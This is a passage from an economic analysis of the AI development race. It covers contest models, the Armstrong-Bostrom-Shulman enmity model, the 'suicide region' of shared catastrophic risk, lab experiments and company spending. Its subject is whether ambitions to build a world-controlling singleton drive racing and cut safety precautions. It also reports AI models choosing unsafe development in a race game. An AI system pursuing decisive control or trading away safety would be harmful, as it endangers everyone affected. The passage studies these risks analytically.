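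When there are more competitors, total effort falls less if one of them comes to value winning less. Four rivals with prizes of 200 each make a total effort of 150. If one prize falls to 100, that rival does best to drop out, and the other three raise their effort from 37.5 to 44 each. The total falls to 133, a drop of 11 per cent, compared with 33 per cent with only two rivals. A real AI company would be unlikely to drop out, since it could make money without coming first, but the others could plausibly respond to a weaker field by increasing their effort.

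### How a bigger prize attracts competitors

A bigger prize may also bring in new rivals. With V at 100, going from two rivals to four raises total effort from 50 to 75, even though each rival's effort falls from 25 to 18.75. If hopes or fears about a singleton led people to found two of the four labs, those hopes or fears would account for 25 of the 75 units, even if all four labs now ran on commercial motives alone.

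Corchón gives a formula for the number of rivals when anyone can enter. Each of n rivals expects to gain V ÷ n², and new ones keep arriving until that gain falls to ρ, the amount they could earn by doing something else. In the basic contest this gives

n = √(V ÷ ρ)

If ρ is 6.25, a prize of 100 supports four rivals. A prize of 120 still supports only four, because a fifth would expect 4.8, which is less than ρ. The prize would have to reach about 156 to attract a fifth rival, whose entry would raise total effort only from 117 to 125. Entry therefore raises total effort most when there are few competitors, as there were in AI when the first labs devoted to AGI appeared.

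Limited budgets do not reverse the general pattern. *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained* (Che and Gale, 1997) found that rivals with limited budgets in a Tullock contest still spend less in total than the prize is worth, even when others can enter. The paper adds that when competitors have to borrow, total spending can understate the contest's true cost to them.

### Evidence from drugs, disk drives and proteins

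Economics textbooks often illustrate races with two drug companies chasing one patent. Cockburn and Henderson's *Racing to Invest?* tested whether drug companies behave that way, using confidential data from ten large firms. The firms accounted for about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research, and the data covered 20 years of spending on individual research programmes. Cockburn describes the work in a chapter of a 1999 Office of Health Economics (OHE) volume.

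The firms did not behave as if they were racing for a limited set of discoveries. In such a race, firms should spend more when their rivals do, but spending was only weakly correlated between firms once Cockburn and Henderson allowed for events that affected every firm, such as scientific breakthroughs. By far the best predictor of a programme's budget was its budget the year before. One firm's discoveries should also have left less for the others to find, but a firm whose rivals were 10 per cent more productive than average was itself about 2 per cent more productive, apparently because firms learned from one another.

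This counts against the idea that each competitor must speed up whenever another does, but the Tullock contest doesn't predict that either. Between two equal rivals, a small increase by one gives the other no reason to change. Among four equal rivals, if three together add three units, the fourth does best to cut about one. Demand for the drugs also had little effect on research budgets, which fits the model less well, because larger demand means a larger prize and should have raised spending. Spending may have been slow to respond, since drug companies rarely open or close programmes and usually keep funding steady for three to five years. AI companies that raise capital spending by 74 per cent in a year are less bound by their old budgets.

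Cockburn's explanation is that drug research offers many prizes rather than a single winner-take-all prize. Much of the AI market is similar, since several developers can find customers and copy each other's methods. A singleton would be a winner-take-all prize in the strictest sense. The drug study is therefore better evidence about the ordinary AI race than about any racing that singleton ambitions might add. Cockburn also warns that the ten firms studied may not be typical, that the study covers drug discovery but not later development, and that rivals may give up when they see a big enough lead, which would also produce a weak correlation.

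In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997), disk-drive makers behaved more like racers. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more, though the effect was weaker when there were many entrants. The basic Tullock contest can't explain this because it takes place at a single moment, and two rivals with equal prizes and costs make equal efforts even if one has better odds from the start. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), firms build up knowledge over time, and under some conditions the one behind works harder to catch up. If AI developers do the same, the kind of comfortable lead Aschenbrenner wanted might soon shrink.

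Part of the leader's slowness may have had nothing to do with racing. Igami (2013) estimated that at least 51 per cent of established disk-drive firms' lag behind new entrants came from reluctance to undercut their own products, even though they had strong motives to get in first. V should therefore be a competitor's gain over its present position, and a company with a profitable AI model has less to gain from a new one than a newcomer does. *Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether AI firms face payoffs like those in Lerner's industry, where the maker of the densest drive could take a large share of the market. The comparison seems fair for ordinary AI products, but it does not hold for a decisive lead, because trailing disk-drive firms could expect another round of competition.

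The closest test of prize size comes from biology. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies scientists who compete to be first to publish the structure of a protein. Structures that looked more promising in advance, and so offered a bigger prize, attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and with lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing first. Estimating the effect of singleton aims would require a similar comparison between AI labs with stronger and weaker motives to win, but no similar group of labs exists.

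All the calculations above assume that rivals know what winning and losing are worth, but the scientists Hill and Stein surveyed did not. According to iSchools, an association of information schools, Hill and Stein asked 877 structural biologists how likely a competitor was to publish before them. The average guess was 27 per cent, but the true figure was 3 per cent. The biologists also thought that being beaten would lose them nearly three times as many citations as it really did. Together these errors made the expected loss look more than 20 times too large. AI leaders have even less evidence for estimating how likely a rival is to create a singleton and how much they would lose if that happened, since nobody has ever built one. The L that drives their effort could therefore be far too high or far too low.

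The model also assumes that a prize ten times as large is ten times as attractive, but few people would value controlling the world ten times as much as controlling a tenth of it. If each increase in power appeals less than the last, singleton ambitions add less effort than the size of the prize suggests. Fear may not level off in the same way, because a leader who expects a rival's singleton to destroy everything he cares about could consider that loss greater than any prize he hopes to win.

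## How the wish to beat rivals changes the risks competitors accept

Competitors can get ahead by working harder or by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of this choice. In the model, the care a team takes depends on how close its rivals are and how much the teams would mind losing.

### The enmity model

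Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

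Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, since that is its chance of winning without a disaster. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore gains by overtaking if

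s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to

s > Δ ÷ e

So the leader can stay ahead with safety of at most Δ ÷ e, or with complete safety if that figure is above 1. This matches the paper's result. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe if enmity is 0.2, but its safety falls to 0.4 if enmity is 0.5 and to 0.2 if enmity is 1. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 60 and then 80 per cent, although neither team's ability has changed.

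Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found the same formula in the limiting case of a more general model. They also found that the follower chooses a safety level of (1 − e) times the leader's. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the follower chooses 0.2, which makes the two scores equal. The leader would fall behind if it took any more care.

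Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation above uses only the follower's. If the follower hates losing, even a leader who wouldn't mind losing to a safe rival has to cut corners, because the follower could win only by being less careful than the leader. A trailing competitor's fear that the leader will form a singleton can therefore make the leader's AI more dangerous, whatever the leader wants.

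More teams also make the race more dangerous when capabilities are public, because the best two are usually closer together. If μ is 1, the average gap between first and second is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The formula in the paper then gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |

For two teams with enmity of 0.2, raising enmity to 0.5 does slightly more harm than adding three teams. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the harm, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. The number of teams may also stay small without intervention. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) found that only the most competitive teams would take part in a winner-takes-all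 race.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, full enmity and a μ of 2, the risk of disaster is then zero, compared with 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if all capabilities are public. Public knowledge raises the risk here because teams that know they are close cut their precautions most. When enmity and μ are both low, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

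Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the model, so that a higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. Cutting safety then improves a competitor's chances less, and if luck matters enough, public knowledge of capabilities becomes safer than private knowledge. Real AI developers are somewhere between fully public and fully private knowledge. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are often wrong.

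### How much enmity ordinary rivalry creates

In the Tullock contest, hoping for a gain and fearing a loss of the same size had the same effect on effort. They have different effects on safety, because enmity is a ratio:

e = (value of winning − value of a rival's safe win) ÷ (value of winning − value of disaster)

Fear of a rival's singleton lowers the value a competitor places on the rival's win, which raises only the numerator of the enmity fraction. Ambition raises the value of the competitor's own win, which increases both the numerator and the denominator, because someone with more to win also has more to lose in a disaster. Fear therefore increases enmity more than an equal amount of ambition does.

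Commercial rivals also dislike losing, so the effect of singleton aims depends on how much enmity there would be without those aims. The values in this table are invented.

| What the follower cares about | Own win | Rival's win | Disaster | Enmity | Leader's safety, lead of 0.2 | Leader's safety, lead of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit and survival; second place pays | 100 | 60 | −900 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.5 |
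| Profit and survival; loser gets nothing | 100 | 0 | −900 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus singleton ambition | 600 | 0 | −900 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The same, plus fear of a rival's singleton | 100 | −500 | −900 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Profit only; second place pays | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Profit only; loser gets nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

A follower motivated by profit and survival would much rather lose than cause a disaster, so a leader with a comfortable lead can be completely safe. In a market where the loser gets nothing, adding singleton ambition raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50 per cent, and adding fear raises it to 67 per cent. While chips are scarce, the same change in stakes would mostly bid up their price. This contrast is the main reason to think that singleton aims and fears matter more for risk than for computing power.

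Singleton motives add less to the risk when the race is very close. With a lead of 0.02, ordinary rivalry in the same market already brings the chance of disaster to 80 per cent, and singleton motives raise it to 95 or 97. They also add little if the follower cares only about profit. For such a follower, a disaster is no worse than bankruptcy, so enmity can reach 1 even without singleton motives. A company with limited liability might in theory behave this way, although its managers and shareholders would suffer in the disaster along with everyone else. Singleton motives therefore add most to the risk when the people in charge take disaster seriously and the leader is far enough ahead to be careful.

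Nobody has measured enmity among AI developers, but there are hints about other groups. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered American voters, in which a majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even if the United States might lose its lead over China as a result. That suggests low enmity, but the survey asked about a lead in AI development, which is much less than world domination. At the other extreme, an official who would rather die than live under communism has an enmity above 1. Armstrong and colleagues left such cases out of their model.

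### When everyone shares the disaster

It seems natural that a terrible enough risk would make competitors slow down. The December 2025 model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a reason why it might not. Two players are each deciding whether to deploy AGI first or wait for the other to do it. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and D what each player loses in a catastrophe. S is the share of V that goes to whoever comes second. The expected payoffs are

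deploying first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

waiting = SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines because a catastrophe hits both players, whoever causes it. It cancels out when a player compares the two choices, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision.

Suppose π is 0.8, D is 100, I is 4, and the loser gets nothing. Deploying first is better than waiting if V is above 5, but it has a positive expected value only if V is above 30. If V is 20, the player who deploys expects to lose 8 and the one who waits expects to lose 20, so both rush to deploy. The paper calls the range between 5 and 30 the "suicide region". If D doubles, the region stretches from 5 to 55, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss, without making either player more careful.

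Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a state that holds back can hope to avoid the war, so the prospect of a more destructive war deters it more. In a version of the argument written for the Lowy Institute, competitors in the race take mutual destruction as a given, and it no longer deters them.

Each player may also believe that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. The catastrophe then no longer cancels out, and deploying first gains an extra value of

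D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)

which the paper calls the "saviour premium". If a player puts its own chance at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, the premium is 10. That is more than the deployment cost of 4, so the player would rather deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. A greater fear of catastrophe now makes the player hurry more. This is the singleton ambition of someone who wants to make the future safe, and if both players have it, at least one of them is wrong about who is safer.

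Sharing the prize closes the region by making second place less bad. With the same numbers, the thresholds change as follows:

| Share that goes to second place | Deploying first beats waiting above | Deploying has positive expected value above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 30 |
| 25% | 10 | 40 |
| 40% | 25 | 50 |
| 45.5% | 55 | 55 |

The region disappears when the share reaches

S = (1 − π)D ÷ (I + 2(1 − π)D)

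which is about 45.5 per cent here and approaches a half as D grows. A small share moves the region upwards without making it narrower, so a token gesture would achieve little if V were already large.

The table also helps to separate singleton beliefs from ordinary rivalry. If second place in an ordinary market were worth 40 per cent of the total, the region would still exist, but only for values between 25 and 50. If both players believed that the winner would take everything, they would start to rush at a value of 5. Ordinary firms can also race at a loss without wanting a singleton. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that this happens once the number of firms passes a critical level.

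Sharing has a similar effect in the enmity model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack) supposes that the winner must give part of the prize to good causes. If it gives half, and every team values those causes as highly as its own success, an enmity of 0.5 falls to 0.25. A leader ahead by 0.2 can then raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8. But nobody could enforce such a promise against a winner that had become a singleton.

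### Where the models may go wrong

The suicide region depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy. If both can hold back, the example with V at 20 becomes a trust dilemma, because waiting together gives each player zero and deploying alone means an expected loss of 8. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that an agreement between states not to build superintelligence can hold without enforcement if the chance of disaster is high enough. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance is enough.

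That threshold depends on the value of winning, not on how bad it would be to lose, so ambition can lead a competitor to break a pause that it would keep if it only feared losing. Fear may therefore be the more dangerous motive during a race but the easier one to deal with once rivals can verify each other's actions.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that a high shared risk can stop a race that has already begun. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is intermediate, they may race or pace themselves, and if it is high, only pacing is stable. A firm that pauses can expect its rival to hold back too, because the rival also wants to avoid disaster.

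The firms in this model earn profits continuously in a race that never ends, whereas in the suicide-region model a single deployment decides the outcome. Whether a high risk restrains competitors may therefore depend on whether they think one of them could win permanently. If a singleton is possible, the threat to resume racing later won't deter rivals, because the race may already be over. Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that public information increases the danger, because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to one another afterwards.

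Another objection is that safety and speed are not always opposed. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 paper, a commenter argued that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. This is surely true of mistakes that customers notice, which competition should encourage companies to fix. But a system can be reliable enough to sell and still carry a small chance of catastrophe that no customer would detect. The enmity model applies to precautions that do not pay for themselves. If these are few or cheap, enmity does less damage than the figures above suggest.

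Real competitors also don't know how likely a disaster is. Experts disagree widely about it, whereas the models assume that everyone can calculate it from the precautions taken. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that uncertainty about who will win can make a race safer, but uncertainty about the danger could make it less safe, because the team with the most optimistic estimate will take the least care and may win for that reason. If competitors also overestimate the benefits of winning, as *Against racing to AGI* suggests they may, they give up more safety than the prize is worth to them.

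### Experiments with people and AI agents

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 online participants, each playing a company in an AI race against one other company. In every round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half steps for a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player in front won a prize of 100, but might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices that player had made, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

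The researchers predicted that people facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent would play more safely than those facing 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. This is surprising because only a winner could suffer the setback. Unlike a shared catastrophe, it would hurt the winner relative to their rivals, so it should have been a strong deterrent.

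The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. For a player who was level and had just played safely, the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafely. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Among players who had just played safely, being behind was associated with more unsafe play, but the result was statistically significant only when the analysis also controlled for their first move. Among those who had just played unsafely, players who were behind were estimated to play unsafely slightly less. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

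The experiment shows that people can respond more to a rival than to a danger, even when the prize is modest and no player could dominate another. It doesn't show what singleton aims would add, because the prize and the loser's payoff were the same in every group. To test the enmity model, researchers would need to vary how much players lose when a rival wins safely, and make the disaster harm both competitors.

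In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven AI models. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 for Claude Opus 5, while three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83. People also differed from one another much more than most of the models differed between runs.

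These differences may have little to do with strategy. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Small changes to the prompt also affected play. When leading in races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 6 per cent of the time if the prompt gave its company a cautious executive and 63 per cent if the executive liked risk, although the incentives were identical. How often an AI agent plays unsafely is therefore poor evidence of how strongly a race pushes real developers to take risks.

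## How much racing commercial incentives explain alone

Company accounts are a firmer starting point than models or experiments because they record what competitors spend and earn. If companies would spend almost as much and hurry almost as much just to win customers and earn returns for investors, then singleton ambitions can add only a little to their spending or haste.

### What the companies spend and earn

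Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend as much as $740 billion on data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026, according to figures collected in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the total at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. The four companies and Oracle have also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). That sum includes some leases that last 30 years and some purchases unrelated to data centres.

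Of the four, only Microsoft covered its capital spending from its operations in the third quarter. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion for the year to September, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier.

Amazon justifies this by pointing to its customers. Revenue at AWS, its cloud business, rose 39 per cent to $46 billion in the third quarter (Bishop 2026, *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*). AI revenue is much smaller. In April, when Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion, AWS's AI business was on course for $15 billion a year (Quartz 2026). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders that most of the 2026 spending would start to pay off in 2027 and 2028 (Stocktwits, *Amazon CEO Says Tech Giant Is Going Big On AI*). In the letter, as published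 by Amazon, he expected data centres to last more than 30 years and chips five or six. The spending depends on future demand, but Jassy defends it with the same calculations any large company would use for a factory.

The two leading labs have grown much faster. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year before (Deutscher, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, 2026). Computing took 58 per cent of the $17 billion (Dina, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, 2026). Fortune's November report on the same filing put the operating loss at $567 million and the net loss at $23.3 billion. Most of the net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

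OpenAI is further from breaking even. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) summarises OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which show revenue of $13 billion against costs of $34 billion. It also reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $50 billion a year by the end of September 2026. The Next Web reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, so OpenAI was still spending about two dollars for each dollar it took in.

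Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported.

### How one company's release hurries another

A rival's product can make a company hurry without anyone thinking about a singleton. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had language models but had mostly kept them from the public. Google stood to lose users of its search engine, the source of most of its revenue, and it announced a chatbot called Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October 2025, Altman said that large technology companies had "misstepped" after ChatGPT, which let OpenAI gain some leverage.

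Three years after ChatGPT, Google put OpenAI under the same pressure by releasing Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Altman soon declared a "code red", which Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* describes as a frenzy to keep up. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1, compared with 97 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. These intervals are a poor measure of the pace of development, since a company can give a new version number to any improvement. OpenAI must also have done much of the work on GPT-5.2 before Gemini 3 appeared, so the code red can't have produced the model, though it may have brought the release forward.

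Commercial pressure can also shorten safety testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference.

Companies also have a commercial reason to move fast when no rival is about to release anything. A company with customers waiting loses money on every month of delay, whether or not it believes that anyone could win the race permanently. Anthropic has signed about $530 billion of data-centre leases, and Parekh puts the value of switching on its new capacity a month early at $1.3 billion. He expects that capacity to grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and more than 15 in 2028.

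Competition for customers explains the rush to release models better than singleton ambitions do. Each release earns money but also gives rivals something to study, so a developer that hoped for a decisive lead could keep its best model secret and use it to speed up its own research. Short gaps between public releases are therefore mostly evidence of commercial competition. If singleton ambitions affect speed, they probably do so in internal research, whose pace outsiders can't measure.

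Google DeepMind fits the commercial account less well. Google's cash lets its researchers work without worrying much about revenue, and Hassabis told Axios that he felt no immediate pressure to make money through things like advertising. His lab still pushed hard enough to alarm OpenAI. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, told Axios that critics think Hassabis is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Hassabis may be responding to something other than sales, but this doesn't show that anything beyond profit drives Google as a whole, which has a search business to protect.

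### What the biggest spenders say about superintelligence

If heavy spending required singleton aims, companies whose leaders lacked those aims should spend less. Amazon plans to spend the most.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | What a leader has said |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Andy Jassy: customers will use several models, and early leaders never keep the field to themselves |
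| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | Demis Hassabis: would favour a pause if every competitor joined |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | Mustafa Suleyman: rejects "narratives about a race to AGI" |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | Mark Zuckerberg: wants "personal superintelligence" for everyone |

Jassy told investors in October that 20 years in technology had taught him "that there is not one tool to rule the world" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). He expected that within two or three years, six to eight models would be able to handle at least 95 per cent of customers' work. His stated aim is to be "the meaningful leader", which is the ordinary ambition to rank first. Amazon has a commercial interest in this prediction, because its Bedrock service makes money by offering many developers' models. But Amazon also acts consistently with it by renting computing power to two rivals, OpenAI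 and Anthropic. A company that hoped to end all rivalry would have little reason to do that.

Microsoft is a less clear case. Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, argues in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) for systems with limited autonomy, often confined to one field such as medicine, that keep humans in control. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". In the same week he launched a superintelligence team that he wanted to make the best place in the world to build AI, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) took this as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up. Suleyman also wrote that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster, which he called a collective action problem.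 Microsoft may well be racing, but nothing he wrote suggests that it wants to eliminate its competitors.

Amazon and Microsoft account for just over half of the four companies' planned spending. Amazon's lead reflects more than its size, since its plan for 2026 is about 130 per cent of the cash its operations produced in the year to September. Microsoft's plan is about 93 per cent of its operating cash from its latest fiscal year.

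Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has worried more openly about reaching superintelligence late. He said in a 2025 podcast interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. That sounds like fear of a decisive loss, yet Meta plans to spend less than Amazon.

Four companies are too few for statistical analysis, and a chief executive's public remarks may not reveal his private hopes. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that a company needs a singleton ambition to spend $200 billion in a year. It can't show that Amazon would spend as much if nobody had such an ambition.

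### How much of the spending depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

The cloud companies build data centers partly to rent computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders thought about who might control a superintelligence. Amazon's spending could therefore be an indirect result of other people's singleton ambitions, even if its CEO, Andy Jassy, has none.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730 billion and Anthropic's at $672 billion, compared with $71 billion for Microsoft, the next-largest buyer. Parekh quotes an estimate by The Information that the two labs made up around half of the $2 trillion of business that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle then had under contract but had not yet delivered. AWS's backlog grew from $200 billion in September 2025 (S&P Global, 2025) to $578 billion a year later. If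 the labs signed all their AWS contracts during that year, those contracts would explain about two-thirds of the increase.

Multiplying each company's planned spending by the labs' share of its backlog gives a rough estimate of the dependence. The contract figures come from AIStockWire and Parekh. *Hyperscaler Backlog Hits $2 Trillion!* (Evans, 2026) is the source for the Alphabet and Microsoft backlogs, which date from May.

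| Company | Labs' contracts | Total backlog | Labs' share | Share of 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $248 billion | $578 billion | 43% | $94 billion |
| Alphabet (Anthropic only) | $200 billion | $462 billion | 43% | $89 billion |
| Microsoft (OpenAI only) | $250 billion | $627 billion | 40% | $68 billion |

The total is about $250 billion, or a third of the four companies' $740 billion. It includes nothing from Meta, because the estimate treats Meta as building for itself.

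Current sales give a much lower figure. Anthropic's computing costs were about $10 billion in the third quarter (58 per cent of $17 billion). OpenAI's total costs were about $21 billion, and if half went on computing, the two labs together spent around $20 billion on it. Worldwide cloud infrastructure revenue that quarter was $168 billion, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by the Russian site ServerNews (2026), so the labs' share was about 12 per cent. The same share of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft's spending is about $70 billion, or a tenth of the four companies' total.

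Commercial incentives alone probably explain closer to a third of AI racing than a tenth, because companies build for the customers they expect to have. But contracts can include maximum amounts that a lab never has to spend. Evans complains in *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion* (2026) that people who worry about a bubble ignore how broad and diverse the cloud companies' customers are.

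Singleton aims account for far less than a third of spending. The labs need computing mainly because they have, or expect to have, paying customers. Altman told Stratechery that he expected OpenAI's revenue to pay for its infrastructure deals. Both labs would still have needed data centres if their founders had only wanted to get rich. If neither lab had existed, some of their customers would have gone to Google.

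Contracts can't capture one version of the objection, that a singleton ambition helped start spending that companies now continue for profit. ChatGPT showed that people would pay for this technology, and much of what Google, Microsoft and Meta have spent since is a response to that demand. If a singleton ambition led to OpenAI's founding, it affected whether and when companies entered the race.

### Whether one company can win the market for good

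Investors have heard very different accounts of how this competition will end. In a 2023 pitch document that TechCrunch obtained, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. Altman told Stratechery in October 2025 that he didn't expect AI to be "a winner-take-all market or even close to it," and that he would bet against that outcome for consumer products as well. But in the same interview he said that most people would want a single AI service for their whole life, much as they use Google everywhere, which suggests that the market would not be evenly divided.

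The years in Anthropic's prediction have nearly passed, and different companies have kept taking the lead. Google alarmed OpenAI at the end of 2025. Fortune (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) both judged that Anthropic, then about five years old, had pulled ahead of OpenAI by June 2026, though Axios added that its lead "could be fleeting". That month, Anthropic estimated that many other companies might match its restricted Mythos model within 6 to 12 months, according to the blogger eido-askayo in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

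Prices have also fallen quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* calculated that the cost of using a model as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of text) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A company with a permanent lead would not have had to cut its prices so soon.

The companies' dealings with one another fit a market in which several of them survive. xAI's owner, SpaceX, rents its Colossus computing clusters to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to inter.capital. Computing is scarce enough that Anthropic was struggling in October to get what it needed from AWS, Google and Microsoft, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). It would be strange for SpaceX's leaders to rent out chips that xAI could use if they expected the next few years to settle who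 controls the world. But either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take the computing back.

The 2023 prediction may still hold for newcomers, who would need hundreds of billions of dollars of computing to join the leading group. It may also hold once AI speeds up its own improvement, since several years of followers catching up show only that ordinary leads are short.

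### What investors are paying for

By 4 December, Anthropic's shares stood about 45 per cent above their offer price, according to Fortune, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. A buyer at that price doesn't need to expect Anthropic to become a singleton. If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year and expect the shares to trade at 25 times annual profit in five years' time, the company would then have to be worth about $3.5 trillion and earn about $140 billion a year. Reaching that profit in five years would be extraordinary for any company, but Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in its latest fiscal year without being a singleton.

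The price could also include a small chance of much larger profits. If Anthropic collected the trillions a year that Aguirre thinks replacing workers could bring, and made a profit of $2 trillion, the same assumptions would value it at $50 trillion in five years, or about $31 trillion today. A 1 per cent chance of that outcome would add $310 billion to the value of the shares, and a 7 per cent chance would justify the whole price even if the rest of the business were worthless. So the valuation could include a modest belief in a decisive lead, but probably not a strong one, unless investors doubted that they would ever receive the profits. They might well doubt it, since whoever controlled a singleton could decide what shareholders received.

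Professional analysis of Anthropic concentrates on ordinary business. In June, PitchBook (2026) scored the company on revenue quality, capital efficiency, governance, dependence on others for computing, and the durability of its protection from competitors. It gave revenue quality the most weight. PitchBook noted that companies supplied 80 per cent of revenue and estimated that existing customers were raising their spending by at least 40 per cent a year.

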